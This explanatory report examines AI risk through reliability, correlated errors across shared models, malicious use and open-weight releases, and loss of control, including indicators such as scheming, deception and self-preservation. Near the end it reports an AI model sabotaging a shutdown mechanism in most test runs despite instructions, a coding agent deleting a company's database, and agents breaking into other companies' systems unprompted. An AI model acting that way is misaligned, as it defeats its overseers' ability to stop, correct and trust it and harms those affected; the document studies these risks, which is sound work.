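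Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025 and were less likely to hallucinate, but that no combination of methods yet made them reliable enough for critical uses. Models have improved again since the report came out in February 2026, so its error rates probably overstate those of the best current systems. Meanwhile, deployers have given those systems harder work, with fewer people monitoring them.

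### Security flaws in AI-written code

Software can scan code automatically, so researchers have measured failures in code on a much larger scale. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examines files on the code-sharing site GitHub that credit one of four AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. Of the 7,703 files collected, in three programming languages, 7,117 were suitable for analysis. A scanner found at least one recognised type of weakness in 861 of these (12.1%), and 4,241 weaknesses in all. The programming language seemed to matter more than the tool. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python and 2% to 8% for TypeScript.

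Schreiber and Tippe gathered the files in February 2024, so the models that generated them are long out of date. They could find only code whose programmers said they had used AI, so the sample may include a lot of work by students and beginners. They also had no human-written code for comparison, and human programmers make plenty of mistakes.

Two studies from September 2026 make that comparison and reach different results. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found security flaws in 3.00% of human-written Java code samples, and all three AI models it tested did worse. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared changes that coding agents and humans proposed to real software projects. It found no type of flaw that was more common overall in the agents' changes. One dangerous flaw, leaving passwords and keys in the code, was less common in the agents' changes than in the humans'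 (0.9% against 2.2%). The second study is closer to how professionals now use AI, and it gives little support to the idea that AI code is generally worse than human code.

The quality of the surrounding code may matter more than who writes the next piece. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave recent agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the code already in the project. In 96 tasks that involved building a web application, insecure neighbouring applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4%. The effect was much larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, where the share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower beside insecure code than beside secure code. The larger figure is not an estimate for ordinary programming, because the sample was small and the researchers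 deliberately chose places with a known flaw.

When the researchers asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Asked why they had written it that way, they attributed the choice to existing code in 76.5% of cases. Programmers normally want an agent to match the style of a project, so the failure is partly a specification problem. Telling the agents to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it.

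### Why small error rates matter

An error rate that sounds low can still produce many errors. Suppose the hospital's agent places 40,000 orders a year and gets 0.5% of them, or 200, wrong. If the pharmacist's checks catch 95% of the wrong orders, 10 get through. A check that caught only 70%, about as good as the coding agents' reviews of their own flaws, would let 60 through.

A second check helps only if it catches errors the pharmacist misses. If it also catches 95% of wrong orders, and its misses are independent of the pharmacist's, it cuts the number that get through from 10 a year to one every two years. But if both checks miss the same errors, all 10 still get through.

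A catch rate also depends on the kind of error. Hicks sorts legal mistakes by what can detect them. A free lookup tool can show that a cited case doesn't exist, but only a careful reader will notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. A law firm could find that its lookup tool catches 95% of invented cases and still not know how many misread cases get through.

### When many deployers share one model

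Now suppose that a hundred hospitals each place 40,000 orders a year, with the same error rate and the same checks. On average, 1,000 wrong orders get through each year, whether the hospitals use a hundred different models or share one. But sharing a model makes the hospitals more likely to make the same error at the same time. If a manufacturer introduces a new label and only one of a hundred models misreads it, one hospital orders the wrong dose and can borrow medicine from its neighbours. If all the hospitals use that model, they may all order the wrong dose on the same night and have no medicine to lend each other.

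The faulty update that caused the 2024 CrowdStrike outage was a shared fault of this kind, though in conventional software. Leveson explains why redundancy, the traditional defence, does not work well against such faults. Engineers install a spare pump because two pumps seldom break at once, but a second copy of a program will make the same mistake as the first when given the same input.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts a number on this. It had copies of the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions and found that their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

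10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

So ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Using AI models from different companies protects against shared failures less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be common to several models.

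Errors that models share also affect automated checking. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A hospital that had one model check another's orders could therefore see a reassuring catch rate while missing the errors both models make.

Models can err together without sharing a fault. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but independent forecasters also miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway, and that hard questions alone can make models fail together. The 60% figure is harder to explain this way, because a hard question does not by itself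 lead two models to the same wrong answer, although a question with one very tempting wrong answer might.

Coinciding errors do the hospitals the same damage whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If the fault lies in one company's model, another company's model is a useful backup. If the label is confusing, a different model will probably misread it too, so the manufacturer should change the label.

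Sharing a model also has advantages, because once one hospital reports the misread label, the developer can correct the model for all of them. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence of correlated failures among AI agents in real use is still limited, so most of the evidence comes from tests like these.

Still, hospitals are unlikely to diversify on their own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker while the errors it spreads leave everyone worse off. A hospital that chose a slightly less accurate model for variety would make more errors itself, and most of the benefit would go to other hospitals. But each hospital does have a reason to choose checks that work differently from its model. A maximum dose written into ordinary software would block an order for a thousand times the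 right amount, however many models had misread the prescription.

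## Malicious use: when people use AI to do harm

A maximum dose written into software would block the misread prescription, but it would not stop a pharmacy employee from ordering opioids for patients who do not exist, as long as each order looks normal. The hospital's agent is doing exactly what the employee asks. Malicious use requires only a working system and a person who wants to use it to hurt or rob someone.

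This is the main reason to put malicious use first. Making models more reliable doesn't solve the problem either, because they also become more reliable for criminals. Malicious use has already caused harm. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated likenesses of colleagues.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took this view in July 2025 when the podcaster Theo Von asked what concerned him most. He said he worried "more about people using AI to do bad things" than about AI deciding to do them itself (Business Today, *What keeps OpenAI CEO Sam Altman up at night?*, 2025). He did not rank the dangers so clearly that same week at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington, where he described both promise and peril (Gross, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has life-altering potential*, 2025).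 An article reposted as Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman’s worst-case AI scenario may already be here* lists the three "scary categories" from his talk: a bad actor with AI, a rogue AI, and a society that relies on systems it no longer understands. The writer thought the third troubled Altman most.

Altman does not seem to have withdrawn the podcast remark, but he has since talked more about control. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* describes a later interview in which he worried that a few companies or people might end up controlling AI, and that AI might escape human control. In September 2026 he told Axios that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced that month that it would pause training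 of its most advanced models over safety concerns. In any case, an executive's ranking is weak evidence. Altman knows more than most people about what customers try to do with AI, but a developer has an interest in blaming its customers rather than its product.

### Intent, carelessness and attacks on AI

Intent to harm defines malicious use, and it is easy to confuse with a lack of permission. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts crisis scenarios using separate questions about whether somebody deliberately aims at the outcome and whether that person has authority to use the AI for that purpose. A student who tricks a chatbot past its safeguards out of curiosity has broken the terms of use but meant no harm. A police force that uses AI to hunt down peaceful dissidents may have full legal authority, but Kangeter counts such repression as malicious use, which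 fits the definition.

Malicious use does not include careless use. If a nurse pastes patients' records into a public chatbot to save time, the hospital has a compliance failure. Training might stop the nurse from doing it again, but it would not stop someone who intends to steal the records. "Misuse" is a poor name for this category because the word also covers accidents. Fortune (2023), for example, quotes Altman as saying that in the short term he was more worried about "an accidental misuse case".

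In an attack on an AI system, the system is the target. Someone who steals a model or corrupts its training data has attacked it, but has not yet used it to harm anyone. The same act can be both an attack and malicious use. If an outsider tricks the hospital's agent into sending drugs to the wrong address, he has attacked the agent and used it to steal.

AI agents make intent harder to trace. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology's comments on draft US government guidelines, warns that the link between a deployer's original intent and the eventual outcome weakens as agents act on the results of earlier decisions. Suppose a trader tells an agent to raise profits and the agent defrauds a customer. If the trader neither wanted nor expected the fraud, it is not malicious use, however serious the harm to the customer. For the same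 reason, this category excludes the agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 without instructions to do so.

A practical drawback of defining malicious use by intent is that developers cannot see a user's intent. For example, a security engineer and a burglar may ask an AI the same question about the same lock.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that AI adds beyond what someone could have done without it. Suppose a gang phones 1,000 pensioners a month and persuades 10 to send money. With AI-generated voices, it phones 20,000 a month and persuades 100. The marginal harm is 90 victims, not 100, because the gang would have defrauded 10 anyway. If the gang used AI only to write the script for its usual 1,000 calls and still persuaded 10 people, the marginal harm would be zero.

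The calculation should also include the harm AI prevents. If the victims' banks used AI to block 60 of the 100 payments, 40 people would lose money, which is 30 more than before. Brammer acknowledges that AI also helps defenders, but leaves the balance between attack and defence to a separate study.

AI helps some malicious people more than others. Brammer says technical papers on AI are most useful to malicious people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply what they read but unable to discover it themselves. The same probably holds for answers from a chatbot, since an expert needs little help and a complete novice may not be able to use the answers. Agents are likely to be useful to more novices, because they can carry out steps that a chatbot could only explain.

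How dangerous a model's answer seems also depends on what it is compared with. A model that repeats a library book provides little information that wasn't already available, though it may save someone a week of reading. People who disagree about whether an answer is alarming or trivial are often comparing it with different things.

### How risk changes with access

Brammer's 2023 study for IST distinguished seven levels of access to AI models, which people usually call either open or closed. Access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, matters a lot. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. The table gives her ratings for two of the study's six risks.

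| Level of access | What outsiders get | Risk of malicious use | Risk of compliance failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Low | Low |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description | Low | Low |
| 2. Query access | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | Low to medium | Low |
| 3. Modular access | Answers, plus some information about the model's parts or training | Medium | Low |
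| 4. Gated download | A copy, for people who register or apply | Medium to high | Medium |
| 5. Ungated download | A copy for anyone, perhaps with some parts withheld | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| 6. Fully open | Every part of the model | High | High |

The risk of malicious use starts to rise as soon as outsiders can ask the model questions, while the risk of compliance failure stays low until they can download it. This is because the developer can enforce the rules at levels 2 and 3 by recording what people ask, limiting how often they ask and cutting them off. The developer can do none of this when a downloaded copy runs on someone else's computer.

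Restricting who can get a model helps less than it might appear to. Meta released its LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers it approved individually, and the model leaked online a week after the company began taking requests. Brammer also cites researchers who removed the safety training from a later Llama model for less than $200.

Her most important finding is that after a fully open release, users can alter and spread the model "beyond the jurisdiction of any enforcement authority", and the developer cannot take it back. The European Commission can now order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but it cannot delete copies from computers around the world.

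Brammer's ratings are judgements based on existing research, interviews, a survey and a working group. She says she relied on the group's collective judgement where the literature had gaps. The matrix leaves out the benefits of openness, which she discusses separately. It also does not estimate marginal risk, so a fully open model with no dangerous capabilities would get the same "high" rating as one that has them.

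### Safeguards at each stage

Kangeter argued in a 2024 study that developers and governments can reduce malicious use at any of the seven stages in a model's life, long before anyone uses it.

At the start, developers would disclose where their data came from and remove suspicious material. While designing the model, they would follow security standards that make it harder to steal. Before release, they would conduct red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses. After release, they would monitor the model for misuse and restrict the kinds of applications other companies may build on it. Whistleblowers would receive legal protection and rewards at several stages.

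Kangeter's only proposal for the stage at which people use the model is to use existing law to prosecute those who commit crimes with AI. Police can do this without waiting for a law on AI. But it deters people only if they expect to be caught, so it may work better on a local fraudster than on a foreign intelligence service.

Several of these safeguards weaken as access increases. Developers can't easily monitor an open model or restrict its uses, so Kangeter recommends putting more effort into the early stages for such models. That is sensible, but the $200 experiment shows that users can remove safety training too. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, because removing safety training doesn't give a model knowledge it never had. But a determined user could train the model on the missing material.

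The problem has grown since the two studies appeared. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper warns that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are now released weekly with capabilities close to those of the best models. He counts 7,000 models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Researchers showed in 2023 that safeguards could be removed, and a malicious person can now download a model that someone else has already altered.

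IST's advice has changed too. Its 2025 comments recommend that developers track which misuses they catch, which they miss at first and why safeguards fail. This fills a gap in Kangeter's study, which lists safeguards without measuring how well they work. The comments also suggest treating an AI model as a possible insider threat, like a dishonest employee, in case an agent exceeds its permitted role. This risk goes beyond malicious use as defined here, because an agent could exceed its role without anyone intending harm.

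### Demonstrated ability and observed harm

Evidence about malicious use covers both what AI could help a malicious person do and what malicious people have done with it. People often report alarming test results, which show only what AI could do, as if the harm had already happened.

*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes an audit that the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published on 18 November 2026. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when the investigators asked. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. These results suggest that safeguards are weak, which is especially worrying because the four audited chatbots are among the most widely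 used. But someone with a plan still needs materials and accomplices, and has to avoid the police. To show marginal risk, testers would also have to compare the chatbot's plan with what the same person could have produced using a search engine.

AI can also persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than a survey of opinions would be. The same ability that could help an honest charity raise money could help a fraudster rob people, although people may be warier of a stranger than of a researcher's chatbot.

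The evidence of actual harm is patchier. Kangeter reports that AI-assisted phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money, rose by more than 1,200% in 2023. That shows fraudsters adopted AI quickly, but the percentage is probably so large because there were very few such attacks to begin with, and it doesn't measure how much people lost. He also describes Iranian and North Korean hacking groups that used language models to write deceptive emails.

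Developers publish their own reports of misuse, which give more detail. In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic could ban the accounts, and did, because the model ran on its own servers. The main weakness of such reports as evidence is that they cover only the misuse a developer detects, which excludes misuse by criminals who run a downloaded model.

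Some of the most direct evidence on terrorism comes from Juelich, who interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. They told her they had begun using AI years earlier. According to her article, the group has made AI part of both combat and daily operations. Former members are better placed to know this than outside analysts, though they may misremember or exaggerate. Their accounts cannot show how many attacks would have failed without AI, because the group was killing people long before it used AI.

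*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. This fits with Juelich's interviews better than it might seem to, because small improvements to many tasks could make a group considerably more dangerous even if it could have carried out each attack without AI.

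*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at 1.4%, they are exploiting about twice as many as before, because 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, while 1.4% of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. But attackers did not necessarily use AI to find or exploit these flaws, and the number of people harmed by each one may range from none to thousands. The other 98.6% are mostly evidence of ability, and some of them are good news, because a company can fix a flaw once somebody has reported it.

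There is good evidence that people use AI to do harm, but much weaker evidence about how much harm AI adds. This is enough to justify safeguards against fraud and intrusion now. Nobody has measured the harm from malicious use and from ordinary malfunctions on a common scale, so it has not been established that malicious use causes more.

### Choices that could lead to a major attack

The largest possible harms have no track record to study, so researchers at Harvard used a pre-mortem, in which they imagined that a disaster had already happened and worked out what could have led to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Casper and Juelich are among its authors, so their other work is not independent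 support for it.

Casper told Pazzanese that the authors count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. He expects a major attack to involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

An attack that uses AI follows a series of decisions that people could make differently. A developer decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, and whether to publish its weights. A distributor, such as a website that hosts models for download, decides whether to offer copies with their safeguards removed. Governments decide whether to impose requirements on developers or distributors. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which reviews policy on open-weight models in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should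 release advanced models openly.

The paper ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong, which is good practice in a field full of vague warnings. But the prediction about the type of model is less bold than it sounds, because it excludes only closed models with good safeguards, and the government audit suggests there may not be many of those.

The focus on cyber, biological and chemical attacks also leaves out conventional ones. The plans that the four chatbots produced for the auditors included bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should hire experts in terrorism and take such conventional threats about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This seems right, since most terrorists already know how to use conventional weapons. The casualty threshold similarly leaves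 out harm that is spread across many small crimes. A million frauds of $2,000 each would cost victims $2 billion without ever becoming a major event.

### The dispute over open models

Limits on access burden people who mean no harm. Because a safeguard cannot detect intent, it will sometimes refuse a doctor asking about poisons or an engineer trying to fix a flaw. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and only 0.1% of honest ones. Out of 10 million requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and about 10,000 honest ones. A developer could ask customers to prove who they are, but those customers would give up some privacy.

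Withholding a model's weights has broader drawbacks. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that open models give startups, educators and governments tools they could not otherwise get, and let independent researchers test AI systems directly. Brammer adds that openness can prevent a few companies from dominating the technology, a danger Altman has described. Some safety research also depends on access to the weights, including research into how easily people can remove safeguards.

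The main reply is that too much restriction is easier to correct than too much openness. If a filter refuses too many doctors, the developer can adjust it, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Brammer argues that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways. They can keep a model on their own servers and give researchers deeper access to it, or release it in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes tiers of release, in which a developer must assess the risks and demonstrate safety before releasing a model more openly.

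Honest users may also lose more if developers do nothing. Breaking Defense predicts that a major attack would make heavy-handed rules more likely, including surveillance requirements and limits on distributing models. Transformer warns that one serious misuse could end openness. These are political forecasts, but people who value open models have good reason to take them seriously.

Under controlled access, the developer still decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, and it may exclude its harshest critics. An independent body could make that decision instead. A harder problem is that one developer restricting access does not stop others from releasing their models openly. Brammer gave the example of Falcon 40B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates that US rules on domestic developers would not have covered.

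Developers can use marginal risk to decide whether to release a particular model. If the model is no more capable in dangerous fields than models people can already download, withholding it prevents little harm and denies honest users substantial benefits. If it is much more capable, the case for withholding it is strong, although another developer may soon release an equally capable one. Even a few months' delay would give defenders time to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could use it to find them.

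## Loss of control: when people can no longer stop or correct an AI system

Loss of control is a separate category because the usual remedies for the other three depend on people being able to change how a system behaves or switch it off, and here they no longer can. After a compliance failure, a regulator can order the test that a hospital skipped. After a system failure, a developer can correct the code that misread a unit. Malicious use can be harder to contain, since nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, but a fraudster still decides what his copy does, and the police can end the fraud by arresting him.

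Whether people can stop a system affects how much harm an error does. The hospital's agent places about 110 orders a night. If it starts ordering a thousand times the right dose and the pharmacist stops it in the morning, the worst result is one night of bad orders. If nobody can stop it, the harm grows for as long as it keeps running, so a small error may end up doing more damage than a large one that somebody catches.

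People could not learn from a permanent loss of control in the way they learn from failures they can recover from. Judges, for example, now look out for citations invented by AI because lawyers have filed so many of them.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. The 5% is a level of risk that they think would justify action, not an estimate of the actual risk. They concede that, unlike for malicious use, "hard evidence of AI's [loss of control] potential does not yet exist."

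Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that society will very probably face the threat of losing control of an AI system eventually. As AI improves, companies and governments will have strong reasons to give it more access and authority in important settings. At some point a system will have, or be able to get, enough of both to cause a loss of control. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger one, so solving misalignment would remove only one of the two triggers.

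Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but invented ones can illustrate their argument. If the chance of a trigger is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If safeguards halve the yearly chance every ten years, the chance over the century falls to about 18%. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards will improve faster than the systems they are meant for.

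### Three definitions and the cases they cover

IST's definition requires that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome. In their introduction, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead say that the operator cannot return the *system* to an earlier safe state. An operator may be able to restore an agent from a backup but not recover the money it has paid out. The two versions still seldom lead to different answers, because an operator who can restore the agent can usually also constrain what happens next.

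The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is much broader. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
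- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably, in a way that is harmful to humanity.

Under this definition, nearly every system failure is a loss of control, because none of the items requires that people be unable to stop the system, and only the last mentions harm. The misread prescription would qualify under the first item, although the pharmacist simply sent the boxes back.

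The phrase's breadth does less harm than it might, because the bill attaches no emergency powers to it. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely such scenarios are. There is a case for recording small departures, since they may be early signs of large ones. But Congress would find it hard to interpret a total that counted misread units together with disabled shutdown controls.

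The same problem affects counts of real incidents. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. These include reports of systems lying and ignoring instructions. Ignoring an instruction meets the bill's definition of loss of control but not IST's.

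Stix and colleagues divide the subject by degree. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 of these were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They ranked the 12 by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This gave them three degrees:

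- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, which people can contain fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage, which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: the most severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded loss of control and four were strict. Because none was a deviation, Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government assessment of national emergencies.

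They convert each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale is logarithmic, so a loss ten times as large adds about 7 points. A loss of $1 million scores 41, the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and extinction, priced at $550 trillion, scores 100. The smallest loss among the 12 scenarios was $30 billion, which scores 71.

The weakness of this method is that they use one dollar figure for both severity and persistence. They admit that the two are not always equivalent, but their chart can't show an event that is severe but brief, or one that is small but persistent, like the hospital's unstoppable orders. The table applies the three definitions to the hospital case and four others, including a scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss, in which an AI system locks administrators out of vital infrastructure.

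| Case | IST | Senate bill | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misreads a unit and a pharmacist corrects the order | No | Yes | Deviation |
| An agent keeps ordering medicines and hospital staff cannot stop it | Yes | Yes | Deviation |
| An AI system locks administrators out of vital infrastructure, and recovery is slow | Yes, until they regain access | Yes | Bounded loss of control |
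| An AI system acting against its instructions causes human extinction | Yes | Yes | Strict loss of control |
| People stop overseeing a system that follows its instructions | No | No | Outside the study |

IST's definition is the most useful for separating the four categories, because the hospital needs the same kind of help whether it is losing $100,000 or $10 billion. But Stix and colleagues are right to worry about "crying wolf", because people may stop taking the phrase "loss of control" seriously if it covers both a stuck ordering agent and the end of humanity. Anyone who reports a loss of control should therefore say how large it is and how long it will probably last.

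The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that, taken literally, this covers a model that cheats on a test. They think the drafters meant something more serious, because the code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market.

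### Active and passive loss of control

In an active loss of control, the AI system undermines human control, whether or not it has anything like an intention to. In a passive loss of control, people themselves stop exercising control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues credit the distinction to Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. A system must be able to undermine control, which would probably require it to make and follow long plans, deceive people and keep running despite attempts to shut it down. It must also tend to use these abilities in harmful ways, and somebody must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. A model that answers questions about train times may meet the first two conditions and still be unable to do much, while an agent with access to cloud computing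 accounts has many more options.

The harmful tendency usually comes from misalignment, but a person could also cause it by telling a system to resist control. That would often be malicious use as well as loss of control, though Bengio and colleagues note that some people may sincerely believe AI systems should be freer.

Passive loss of control can happen even when the system does not misbehave. Suppose the hospital's agent orders medicine correctly for five years. The pharmacist stops checking the orders, and the staff who knew how to order by hand retire. The stop control still works, but in practice the hospital can no longer use it, because the wards would run out of medicine within days.

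Loss of control can also happen where there was little oversight to begin with. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues imagine an AI system that distributes humanitarian aid. It favors fast delivery, which is easy to measure, and so neglects the people who are hardest to reach. An agency with plenty of staff might notice this within weeks, but in a war zone with no independent monitoring it could last for years. People's control over a system therefore depends on their resources as well as on the technology.

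The last row of the table shows that a purely passive loss of control falls outside all three definitions. IST's definition requires a system to depart from its authorised constraints, which the five-year agent never does. Yet Tkeshelashvili and colleagues clearly have the passive form in mind elsewhere, when they distinguish losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* AI and compare the second with the way Soviet citizens gradually gave up property and free speech to the party. The definition used here has the same gap, since it too requires a system to act outside its limits.

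The two forms need different remedies. A hospital can prepare for the active form with a stop control that the agent cannot affect. Having staff order by hand for one week each year would work better against the passive form. The passive form also makes the active form harder to handle, because staff who haven't checked an order in years will be slow to notice that the agent has opened its own account.

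### IST's indicators and warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to give warning of an attack. An agency decides in advance which events would suggest that an attack is coming, such as a build-up of troops near a border, and then watches for them. Their list for loss of control has seven indicators:

- Scheming: the system secretly pursues misaligned goals while appearing to be aligned.
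- Manipulation: it identifies and exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- Deception: it systematically creates false beliefs in people, by misstatement or omission.
- Self-preservation: it acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: it seeks access, permissions or other outside resources beyond its limits.
- Goal misgeneralisation: it competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations.
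- Model and behaviour drift: its alignment gradually gets worse during use.

An indicator is something to watch for, such as a system avoiding shutdown, while an indication is a documented case of it, such as a test in which a named model avoided shutdown. Separating the two keeps readers from mistaking feared behaviors for documented ones.

However, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count some ordinary faults as indications of loss of control. Under goal misgeneralisation, they cite Schreiber and Tippe's finding that about 12% of AI-generated code files had security weaknesses, and under drift they cite Kalai and colleagues' work on why models guess. A scanner can find an insecure line of code and a programmer can fix it, so insecure code is evidence of system failure and hardly threatens anyone's control.

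The first five indicators describe ways a system could weaken oversight or get beyond its limits. The last two don't necessarily affect anyone's ability to correct the system, though drift would if future systems begin to modify themselves, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues fear. A warning system that reacts to every bug will go off almost constantly, and people will learn to ignore it.

The study then proposes a scale for the overall risk.

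| Level | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Nobody has observed any indications |
| 1 | Low | Indications appear only in research and controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies point to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | Incidents in real use show consistent patterns, or two or more indicators appear together |
| 4 | Severe | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, and there is strategic concealment and measurable harm |
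| 5 | Emergency | Control mechanisms, including containment, are fundamentally compromised, corrections do not work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

At level 4 of the scale and above, people can no longer return systems to a safe state without destructive measures. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that such systems may already be widely used by then, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond. The scale is therefore most useful at the lower levels.

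They declined to say which level applied in February 2026. But Tkeshelashvili told the Institute for Security and Technology in an interview that some of the behaviours were already appearing in systems in real use, where people often dismissed them as "glitches". If so, the level was already above 1.

The upper limit is harder to determine because the criteria are ambiguous. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see three indicators, along with concealment and real damage, in a single case from 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a company's database. That case reaches level 4 if meeting any one of the level's criteria is enough, but not if all are required, because the incidents must also be widespread. The company also contained the damage quickly, which doesn't fit well with a level at which reversal is in doubt. Until IST specifies how the criteria combine, two careful people given the same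 evidence could choose levels two steps apart.

### Experiments on single models

Much of the best-known evidence comes from models that are now out of date. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let a test environment shut down during a task. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Some models did so despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

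When Palisade stated more clearly that shutdown took priority over the task, some models resisted less often, though they still resisted sometimes. This suggests that some of the sabotage happened because the models put the instruction to finish the task ahead of the instruction to allow the shutdown, rather than because they wanted to survive. For the operator, an agent that ignores a shutdown to finish its task is just as hard to stop as one that does so to preserve itself.

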